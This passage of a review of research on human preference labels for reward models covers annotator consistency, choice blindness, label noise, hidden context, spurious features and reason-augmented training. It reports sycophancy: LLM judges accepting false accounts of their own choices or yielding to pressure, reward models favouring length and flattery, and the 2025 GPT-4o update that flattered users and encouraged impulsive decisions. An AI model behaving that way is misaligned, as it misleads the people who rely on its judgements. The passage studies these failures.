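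One annotator might rate all five prompts about self-harm at 90, while another rates three of them at 90 but gives 10 to the two that ask how to help a friend. The second annotator's ratings vary because the prompts differ, but the measure would probably favour the first, who reacted to the topic instead of reading each request.

This could also explain why the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, since people who make exceptions for harmless requests will tend to have both lower averages and more varied ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues instead take the difference as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter does not seem to single out a social group. But it removes a more lenient way of judging, which makes the labels stricter. Whether it also improves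 a reward model is, as the researchers say, an open question.

Repeating actual pairs would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The test can expose random answers, since someone who chose between two responses at random would match at least 15 of 20 earlier choices only about 2 per cent of the time. But someone who always chose the shorter response would match all 20, so a high score doesn't establish that an annotator followed the guidelines.

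### Reasons for choices that annotators never made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Psychologists call failing to notice "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants spotted only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

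Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For some pairs, after the participant chose a response, a new page showed that response and asked them to justify the choice. On four pairs per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, with a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. The other response was no longer visible.

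Participants did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

It is safer to say that participants failed to report a swap than that they failed to notice it, because a swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly stated in the justification that the response shown was not the one they had chosen. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation although they had not objected to any of their four swaps. Some justifications fitted the response that the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that part of the original judgement survived.

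Participants had already made their choices before the swap, so the experiment does not show that the labels were wrong. It also does not show that people had no preferences. Wu notes that participants agreed with the original dataset's labels only 56.1 per cent of the time and links this to unstable labels, but two people can also disagree because they hold firm but different views.

The experiment confirms that a fluent rationale does not prove what caused a choice. However, a reader who knew some astronomy could still check the praise for the Lucifer answer and reject it.

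Rationales could have exposed the swaps. The database held each participant's real choice, but many participants praised the response that had replaced it, so an auditor who compared the two records would have found a conflict. The same check could catch an ordinary software fault that displays or saves the wrong response, which a label alone would not reveal. Keeping both responses on the screen while annotators explain their choices would also make such faults easier to notice.

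### Language models told that they chose the other response

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent.

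The models could still read their earlier answers, so most needed only to look back. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still corrected the experimenter almost every time, so not all models had this weakness.

Open pressure had a much stronger effect. The experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models that received this version had a median acceptance rate of 91.4 per cent.

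An AI annotator usually labels a pair in one step and nobody argues with it afterwards, so these rates do not measure how often its labels are wrong. They matter when a developer asks a model to review or defend a label. If the developer reveals which answer they prefer, the model may simply agree instead of giving a second opinion. Having the model judge the pair again in a new conversation would be safer.

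### What swapped labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, Wu took about 160,000 pairs from the same Anthropic data and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of them. Wu then trained two reward models on these pairs, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs correctly and how far apart it scored the two responses.

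Swapping 10 per cent of labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30 per cent swapped, its accuracy was still above 61 per cent, and it fell to chance when half the labels were wrong. The average gap shrank much faster. For DeBERTa, it halved when about 16 per cent of labels were wrong, and for Gemma, when about 33 per cent were.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If annotators really prefer A with probability p, and a random share s of labels is swapped, the recorded probability becomes

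p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

If the true gap is 2, p is 0.88. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, p′ is 0.80 and the gap falls to about 1.4. With 30 per cent swapped, p′ is 0.65 and the gap is about 0.6. Response A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which response is ahead, so it hardly reflects the smaller gap.

Smaller gaps between rewards still affect training, because halving every reward has the same effect on the language model as doubling the penalty for drift. With limited data, random errors also change some rankings. At 10 per cent corruption, DeBERTa reversed its ranking of about 11 per cent of test pairs.

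To see the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each corrupted reward model to select the highest-scoring response from increasingly large groups. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. When half the labels were wrong, the selected responses scored no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the groups grew. The model used for the final scoring was trained on labels on which people often disagreed, so its scores don't directly measure what anyone wanted.

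Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30 per cent with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Wu argues that choice blindness would affect the small-gap pairs most often. The evidence comes from the language-model judges, which accepted a false account more readily when their initial preference was weak. The human experiment did not swap any stored labels.

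Real datasets contain large errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Fixing the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by reading the data months after the dataset's release.

Reward models tolerate random errors best, so carelessness may do less harm than a shared misunderstanding among annotators. If 60 per cent of annotators penalise a safe reply because the user was abusive, the reward model will learn to score such replies lower, and more labels from the same workforce will make it more confident. The held-out labels will contain the same mistake, so the model will still appear accurate.

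### Distressed annotators

A shared error could also come from working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress or distressing material changes what annotators reward, but they have not shown that it does. For example, an annotator who has spent weeks reading about abuse might come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation.

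They extend the Bradley–Terry model by letting the scores depend on the annotator's state s:

P(A preferred to B in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities across all the states annotators worked in. Suppose rested annotators choose a plain warning over a soothing reply 70 per cent of the time, and distressed annotators 40 per cent. If each group supplies half the labels, the average is 55 per cent, and the gap between the two replies' scores falls to 0.20, from the 0.85 that rested annotators alone would produce. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of 55 per cent more precise. Agreement checks would miss the problem if most annotators were under similar strain.

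Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state five predictions and plan a pilot study of publicly available chat models. They would measure features such as emotional vocabulary, how early a reply validates the user's feelings, and how much of the reply is validation before the advice starts. They have not yet shown that these features are reliable measures.

Even a clear result would leave the cause uncertain. A model might be effusive because its developer asked for warmth in the guidelines or because annotators reward agreement with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore do not claim to infer any model's training history. Most public evidence of strain also comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who compare chatbot responses.

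A developer could test the idea more directly by giving the same annotators equivalent sets of pairs before and after difficult work, in random order, and comparing their choices. This would require work schedules and annotator histories, which outsiders rarely have. If the choices changed, the remedy would be to shorten shifts or separate safety labelling from preference work, and then relabel the affected pairs.

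### What gold questions measure

Developers often check annotators by mixing in gold questions, which are items the developer already has an answer for. Annotators don't know which items these are, and the developer may retrain or remove an annotator who misses too many.

A low score on gold questions can have several causes, including carelessness and disagreement with the designers. Suppose a test has 20 gold questions, each with two possible answers, and four concern deflections that the designers consider safe. A careful annotator who considers deflection unsafe gets those four wrong and scores 80 per cent. A careless annotator who guesses on eight questions and answers the rest correctly also scores 80 per cent on average. A cutoff of 85 per cent would remove both at that score. The developer can distinguish them by looking at which questions they missed, since the careful annotator's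 errors all concern deflection.

When designers write the gold labels, the score measures how closely annotators agree with the designers, which is the right test only for annotators who are meant to stand in for the designers. Oesterling and colleagues suggest comparing the rules behind the gold labels with those of different annotator groups to find where the gold labels fail to represent those groups.

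Filtering by gold questions also makes later agreement hard to interpret. If everyone who objects to deflection has left the project, the remaining annotators will agree about it, and the developer may conclude that the guidelines are clear.

Developers can reduce these problems by separating questions that test attention from questions that test knowledge of the policy. Any attentive reader would answer the first kind correctly, such as a question about a response that merely repeats the prompt. Each question of the second kind should come with the clause that decides it. If the designers cannot find a clause that settles whether a deflection is safe, for example, they should amend the guidelines before they mark anyone wrong.

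## How a reward model goes wrong when the reason is missing

A reward model could learn the wrong reward even if every annotator who labeled its training data understood the guidelines, agreed with them and labeled carefully, because the same choices may fit several rewards almost equally well.

### Two rewards that agree on most pairs

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, study this problem with a reward built from two features. For example, z₁ might measure how truthful a response is and z₂ how closely it follows the user's instructions. The reward is

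r = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much truthfulness counts. Stakeholders have some value of α in mind, but a preference label doesn't record it.

An annotator's choice between two responses depends only on how they differ, here by δ₁ in truthfulness and δ₂ in instruction-following. Ignoring random error, she prefers the first response when αδ₁ + (1 − α)δ₂ is positive, where α is the weight she gives to truthfulness. If the first response is better on both features, she prefers it whatever α is, so her label contains no information about α. Her label can provide that information only when the features favour different responses.

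Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that the two differences follow a normal distribution, each with a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The features then favour different responses in this share of pairs:

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Not all of these pairs distinguish between two particular rewards. Suppose stakeholders care equally about both features (α = 0.5), but the reward model has learned to reward truthfulness alone (α = 1). The two rewards produce different labels when δ₁ and δ₁ + δ₂ have opposite signs. The correlation between those two quantities is √((1 + ρ)/2), so the share of pairs with different labels is

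arccos(√((1 + ρ)/2))/π

| Correlation ρ | Features favour different responses | Labels differ between α = 1 and α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 67% | 33% |

If ρ is 0.9 in the developer's data, the wrong reward model gives the intended answer on 93 per cent of held-out pairs. But the responses change once the reward model is used to train a language model. The language model might, for instance, get better at following instructions by making things up, so that the more obedient response is often the less truthful one. If ρ falls to −0.5, the reward model's error rate rises from one pair in 14 to one in three.

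Random labelling errors make the problem harder to see. If annotators reverse 20 per cent of labels at random, the correct reward model matches 80 per cent of held-out labels and the wrong one matches 76 per cent. When ρ is high, the pairs on which the two rewards disagree also tend to be close calls, where annotators make the most mistakes.

As long as ρ is below 1, enough data would eventually reveal α, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as a statistical difficulty rather than a strict failure of identification. If ρ were exactly 1, every value of α would produce the same labels, and no amount of data would reveal it. Real reward models face a harder task because they receive only text and have to work out which features matter as well as how much.

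### What would make choices sufficient

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow a framework from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with questions such as what would have happened to a patient on a different drug. The prompt and two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. An annotator has a potential label for every pair of responses she could have seen, but the data contains labels only for the pairs she did see, so the reward model has to predict the rest.

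Three assumptions make this possible:

- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the pairs an annotator sees are unrelated to how she would judge them.
- **Positivity:** every possible prompt and pair of responses has some chance of appearing.

In practice, no dataset of text could satisfy the third assumption, because it will lack nearly all possible responses. The researchers instead assume that the features include everything that affects the reward, and that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. The labels on pairs with the same features as a new pair then show how annotators would judge the new pair.

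None of these assumptions requires annotators to give reasons, so in principle choices alone can be enough if the developer has the right pairs. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model might succeed under weaker ones. But some combinations of qualities are naturally rare. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so a dataset will contain few that are both complete and succinct, and a reward model will have little evidence about which quality annotators were rewarding.

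### A test with a known reward

To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, whose responses come with scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and instruction-following. They replaced the original preferences with labels generated from the formula above, using α = 0.25, so they knew the correct reward exactly. They selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two features. The reward models saw the text and the labels but not the scores.

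The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data and on pairs where the two features always favoured different responses.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell by less than two points on familiar pairs but by almost seven on conflicts. A developer who checked only familiar pairs would have noticed very little. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is probably closest to ordinary practice.

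Correlation doesn't explain the whole difference between the two columns. Even the model trained on uncorrelated features did about five points worse on conflicts, which are harder because neither response is better on both features. The models were also fairly weak, since the researchers trained only a small network on top of a fixed language model. A stronger model might learn more from the few informative pairs.

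### Hidden context and the Borda count

So far we have assumed one correct value of α, but in real data annotators may be applying different ones. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's expertise, her reading of the guidelines or the purpose she thinks the label serves.

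As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that averaging over hidden context amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another. The option with the most points wins.

For example, suppose a developer collects labels on three explanations of a disease. A is in plain language, B uses some technical terms, and C reads like a journal article. Laypeople make up 55 per cent of annotators and rank them A, B, C. The other 45 per cent are doctors, who rank them B, C, A. The pooled comparisons are:

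- A beats B in 55 per cent of labels.
- A beats C in 55 per cent.
- B beats C in 100 per cent.

A's average win rate is therefore 0.55. B wins 45 per cent of the time against A and always against C, for an average of 0.725. C's average is 0.225. B ranks first, although majorities prefer A to each of the other two.

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison produces the same ranking. With C's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are about 1.52 for B and 0.99 for A. The model therefore predicts that 37 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, but 55 per cent do. More labels from the same people would not correct the error, because a single score for each response cannot reproduce all three percentages.

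B may well be the better choice. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 per cent of annotators rank A last, so a developer looking for a compromise might choose B deliberately. A developer who wanted the majority's favourite would have to choose A. Here, though, the training method determines the choice without anyone having considered it, and the result depends on which responses happen to be in the data. Without C, the data would compare only A and B, and A would win.

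Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A developer could tell from a wide range that people disagree about A, but not that the disagreement is between laypeople and doctors.

*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset that deliberately includes such conflicts. It covers 50 famous people chosen because they differ on subjects such as diet and politics, so the same response can be labeled as preferred for one person and rejected for another. GPT-4 produced the labels by guessing what each person would prefer, so they are not evidence of what these people want, but they can be used to test whether context helps. A language model predicted the labels better when prompted with a written description of the person's preferences than with only the person's name. The descriptions were particularly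 useful on topics where the people disagreed.

### Why recording the objective may not be enough

If hidden context causes the problem, recording it is an obvious remedy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which the objective is correlated with the kind of prompt. Crowdworkers judged only helpfulness on ordinary requests and only harmlessness when they had tried to provoke bad behaviour.

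Siththaranjan and colleagues had created synthetic labels for the missing combinations of objective and prompt type. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the objective matched the prompt type, from half of the 30,000 training examples to all of them. They gave every reward model the objective behind each label.

They compared three designs. The simplest added the objective to the model's input. The second used shared features and a separate score for each objective. The third added a network trained to predict the objective from those shared features, and trained the features to make that prediction difficult. This was meant to stop the model from using the kind of prompt as a reason to score a response higher.

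| Objective matches prompt in training | Simplest design, mismatched test pairs | Third design, mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

When the objective always matched the prompt in the training data, all three designs scored between 64 and 69 per cent on matched pairs but below 55 per cent on mismatched ones, not much better than guessing. The third design helped only when the training data included some mismatched examples. Without them, it did slightly worse than the simplest design.

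Recording each annotator's objective is therefore not enough if annotators with different objectives never judge the same kind of pair. The developer also has to have some of them swap the kinds of pairs they judge. The mismatched labels were synthetic, so the exact percentages might differ with real annotators.

### Length and flattery

The best-known spurious feature is length. Singhal and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that reward models often favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. The same year, Saito and colleagues found a similar bias in language models acting as judges, so replacing human annotators with such models does not necessarily remove it.

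Another failure is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), Sharma and colleagues found it in several assistants trained with human feedback. They also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. The reward models may therefore have learned this preference correctly from the labels.

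Whether length or agreement is a spurious feature depends on what stakeholders want. A complete answer is often longer than an incomplete one, and a user who asks for encouragement may want a response that agrees with her. A correlation between length and preference can't show how much of it stakeholders intended. Someone has to specify, for instance, that a response should get no reward for padding but should get some for a useful warning.

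These biases persist. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) still gives verbosity and sycophancy as its main examples of features that predict labels without tracking quality. However, reward models have become much better at resisting some differences in style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and controls their style, chiefly length and formatting. The table shows accuracy when the two responses are equal in style and when the wrong one has the better style.

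| Reward model | Equal style | Wrong response has better style |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first two rows are earlier models, and the first of these did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. The last three are among Liu and colleagues' own models, all trained on the same 26 million pairs. The best of them lost only 8.5 points when style favoured the wrong answer, but the smallest lost 23, so good data did not make every model equally resistant to style. The benchmark also does not measure flattery, which can change the substance of an answer as well as its style.

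### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In a prominent case of sycophancy, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025, and the model became noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

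According to OpenAI, the update introduced an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. The company believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

The thumbs signal came from users, not trained annotators. A user rates one answer to her own question, with no guidelines and usually no second response to compare it with. She might press thumbs-up because the answer was correct, solved her problem or was kind about her business plan. The episode is therefore poor evidence that trained annotators reward flattery, but better evidence that it is risky to optimise a signal before deciding what it should measure.

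### When opposite preferences cancel out

Mixing pairs with opposite preferences may also lead a reward model to depend on style. Liu and colleagues noticed this in early experiments, where their reward models tended to learn spurious features such as text format. They give no figures and left the observation out of the main paper because they had not studied it enough.

The Bradley–Terry model suggests why a reward model could go wrong when the labels omit annotators' reasons. Suppose half of annotators want detailed answers, half want brief ones, and everyone slightly prefers bullet points. Detail adds 2 points to a response's score for the first group and subtracts 2 for the second, while bullet points add 0.3 for both. A detailed answer with bullet points then beats a brief one without them 91 per cent of the time in the first group and 15 per cent in the second, or 53 per cent overall.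 A brief answer with bullet points beats a detailed one without them equally often overall. In the pooled labels, detail makes no difference and bullet points predict the winner, even though every annotator cares far more about how detailed an answer is.

In another informal observation, Liu and colleagues found that writing a specification of the preference for each pair improved labels from language models and could help them avoid mixing conflicting preferences.

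Their main experiments offer some indirect support. They collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, and language models wrote a list of desired qualities and a guideline for many of the pairs. In one experiment, the same annotators checked three comparable sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised a reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also saw the written qualities and guidelines, the score reached 72.1. When they could also use search engines and AI assistants to check facts, it reached 74.2.

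The written criteria therefore seem to have added 0.7 points, but reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling already differed by up to 0.6 points. The larger gain came with the tools. Like the criteria in *Omni-Reward*'s training data, the written criteria were guesses by language models, not records of anyone's reasons.

In an earlier version of the project, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set did not improve the model, while adding curated pairs steadily raised the score. The uncurated pairs may have repeated the same correlations, but wrong labels would also explain the result. Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels shows how such errors weaken a reward model.

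### Removing a spurious feature with ties

The main counterargument is that developers can often fix a reward model without asking anyone for reasons. If a model rewards length instead of accuracy, they can add pairs in which the more accurate response is not the longer one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, although they also suggest collecting rationales.

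A developer can even do this without new judgements from annotators, by adding ties. A tie here is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. In the warfarin example, the developer could take response A and write a longer version that contains the same advice and some friendly padding. The training data then treats each version as the winner half the time. If m is the gap between their scores, the loss is

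loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when m, the difference between the two scores, is zero. If the reward model scores the padded version two points higher, the loss rises to 1.13, and training moves the scores closer together.

Moya and colleagues study which ties are most useful. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which don't. A model can learn to rely on a spurious feature because preferred responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a core feature. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove them.

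A tie helps more when the model scores the two versions further apart. The force with which it pushes the scores together is ½·tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between them. That force is 0.38 for a gap of 2 but only 0.05 for a gap of 0.2, and a tie does nothing if the scores are already equal. A developer could therefore train a model on the ordinary preferences, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, keep those with the widest gaps, and train a new model from the same starting point with those ties included.

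Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best way to choose ties using the gaps alone, if the spurious differences in the pool follow a particular normal distribution and the ties have a small total weight in training. They also derive a method that needs more computation, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each tie would reduce its reliance on spurious features. This method can identify ties that would increase that reliance, which is not possible from the gaps alone.

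The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, using direct preference optimization. In one task, the model recommended hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also predicted the better hotel in the training data. In the other task, the safer response was always preferable and usually contained more of a particular emoji. The researchers then reversed the correlations with the seven details and the emoji in the test data.

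With 500 ties chosen by score gap, the model picked the right hotel 92.1 per cent of the time, against 74.6 per cent with 500 ties chosen at random. Even 300 ties chosen by score gap did better than 750 random ones. On the emoji task, the figures with 500 ties were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. The advantage shrank as the number of ties approached the size of the pool, because both methods then chose nearly the same ties.

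### What the developer must already know

These experiments worked without rationales, but the researchers already knew which features were spurious. They made the ties by replacing the seven irrelevant hotel details or deleting the emojis. Moya and colleagues assume that a pool of reliable ties already exists. They say that extending the method to natural preference data would require a similar way to change the spurious feature without changing anything else, and a way to decide how many ties to use.

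Deleting an emoji rarely changes what a response means, but other features are harder to isolate. Shortening a medical answer might remove a necessary caution. Rewriting a response so that it no longer agrees with the user would make it less accurate whenever the user is right. A developer who recorded the two versions as a tie in either case would be training the reward model to ignore an important difference in quality.

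Each tie also encodes an assumption about intent. Recording a warm and a plain version of the same advice as equal trains the reward model to give warmth no value. If stakeholders did want some warmth, the ties would remove a preference that annotators had expressed correctly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a related method, RRM, as treating every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as spurious. Those features would include padding, but they could also include politeness.

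Ties also cannot determine how to weigh two qualities that stakeholders want. In the first example, truthfulness and instruction-following both deserve some reward, so neither is spurious. To find α, a developer needs pairs in which one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better, and someone with the authority to decide which response to prefer.

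## Training reward models on reasons as well as choices

Adding ties to the training data works only if the developer already knows which features are spurious. An annotator's stated reason can supply some of that knowledge for each pair. If she writes that she chose response A because it warns about bleeding, a training method can push the reward model to score A higher for that warning and not for being short.

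Whether reasons improve a reward model depends largely on how they are used in training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a model trained to write a justification before its verdict was no more accurate than one trained only on the verdict. More recent methods use the reasons to change the loss or the reward.

### Scoring along the direction of a reason

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ReCouPLe and tests it on simulated robots. In one test, a robot arm has to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the training data, so a reward model could predict every label from colour alone. Each preference pair also comes with a reason, "the cube is larger".

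A neural network turns each recording of the robot into a list of numbers, or vector, φ. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason's vector and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ splits the reward in the same way, into r∥ and r⊥. If the annotator preferred A, the main terms of the loss are

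−log σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B)) + λ · (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied only to the part of the reward that the reason accounts for. The second penalises any difference in the rest of the reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A further term stops r∥ from making up the whole reward.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors have one entry for size and one for redness, and that the large red cube leads by one point on each. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model adds these into a gap of 2, which gives a loss of 0.13, and it treats size and colour alike. ReCouPLe counts only the size point in the first term of its loss, which comes to 0.31, and adds a penalty of λ for the redness point. Training therefore widens the score gap for size and closes the one for redness.

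In a real model, no entry is marked "size", so with only one task the network could satisfy both terms by placing colour along the reason's direction. Training on several tasks that share the reason protects against this. When the robot has to place the larger cube in a bin, that cube is always blue, so a direction that represented redness would predict the labels correctly in the other task but wrongly in this one. The reason helps by linking the two tasks, but the data still has to include cases in which size and colour predict different labels.

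Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still scored the correct recording higher.

| Training on both tasks | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reason as a separate training target | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, reasons on 25% of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, reasons on 50% of pairs | 76.7% | 94.7% |
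| ReCouPLe, reasons on all pairs | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Pairs without a reason contributed only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs produced most of the benefit. The small reversal on picking between 25 and 50 per cent is probably chance, since the main figures are averages of only three runs. But every pair in this test had the same reason. With hundreds of different reasons, a quarter of the pairs might include only one or two examples of some reasons.

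The second row of the table suggests that the penalty matters more than the reason itself. The method in that row was also given the reasons, but it could still use colour to score the recordings. Without the penalty, ReCouPLe's average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87 to 73 per cent.

With four tasks instead of two, the method did worse than training on choices alone at pulling the larger cube, scoring 86.0 per cent against 90.7 per cent. A looser version requires only that the gap along the reason exceed the gap elsewhere. It helped little with the cubes but worked better when the reasons varied. In a test with misleading background colours, accuracy on pushing a puck was 37 per cent for training on choices alone, 71 per cent for the strict version and 79 per cent for the looser one.

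Hwang and colleagues scripted these reasons along with the labels, rather than having annotators write them, so in the cube tests the stated reason was always the true one. For other tasks, they drew reasons at random, favouring the largest contributor to a known reward, which simulates a person who sometimes mentions a secondary factor. They did not test reasons that people had made up after choosing.

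If a pharmacist preferred response A for its brevity but gave accuracy as her reason, ReCouPLe would push the reward model towards accuracy. This would mainly be a problem for a developer studying what pharmacists like. An incomplete reason is riskier, because if she valued both the warning and the plain tone but mentioned only the warning, the strict version of ReCouPLe would train the model to give tone no weight on that pair.

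### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no principles

People who explain a judgement often write a paragraph that mentions several qualities. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback", turns such paragraphs into separate judgements that a reward model can learn. The paragraphs came from HelpSteer3-Feedback, in which more than 7,000 people commented on about 41,000 pairs of responses, with up to three comments on each response.

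A comment on response B in the warfarin pair might read "friendly and thorough, but wrong to call a few tablets harmless". It would yield "friendliness of tone: yes" and "accuracy of information: no". The researchers produced and filtered these judgements in five steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the principles behind each comment. For each principle it quotes a supporting passage and states whether the response satisfies the principle: yes, no or partially.
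2. The researchers discard principles whose quoted passage does not roughly match the comment, which removes 2.2 per cent.
3. They discard "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality and not a single criterion.
4. They discard every "partially", or 13.8 per cent of principles, because annotators may mean different things by it.
5. They keep a principle only if each of the other annotators named one with a similar meaning, as measured by a model that compares texts.

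The last step removes the most. Of 1.2 million principles, about 100,000 survived, or 33,000 after the researchers merged matching ones. Three volunteers then checked 126 of them against the original comments, and a majority of the volunteers accepted 88.9 per cent. People wrote the reasons, and a model extracted the principles from them. But the filter also drops anything that only one person noticed. If only a pharmacist mentioned the bleeding risk, her reason would not reach the reward model.

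The reward model reads a prompt, one response and one principle, and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". This replaces the usual comparison between two responses. The reward is

log P(Yes) − log P(No)

A probability of 0.9 for "Yes" gives a reward of 2.2, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.1 gives −2.2. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward can be interpreted on its own, because any value above zero means that, according to the model, the principle is more likely satisfied than not.

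A user can change the criterion by typing a new one into the prompt, without retraining the model. The model should score response A higher for "accuracy of facts" and response B higher for "warmth of tone". Mu and colleagues' Rule-Based Rewards also relied on yes-or-no judgements, but for a short fixed list of propositions, whereas this training data contains 1,414 differently worded principles.

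Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested the model on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also trained a slower version that reasons in writing before it answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, same prompts and responses | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Yes-or-no, principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
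| Yes-or-no, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Yes-or-no with written reasoning, principle chosen for each category | 86.2 | 81.4 |

The score of 81.4 was the highest on the JudgeBench leaderboard on 24 September 2025. The improvement on RM-Bench came mainly from pairs in which the wrong response has the better style. On those pairs, the Bradley–Terry model was 64.2 per cent accurate, and the faster yes-or-no model was 80.5 per cent accurate. This is good evidence that learning about named principles made the model rely less on style.

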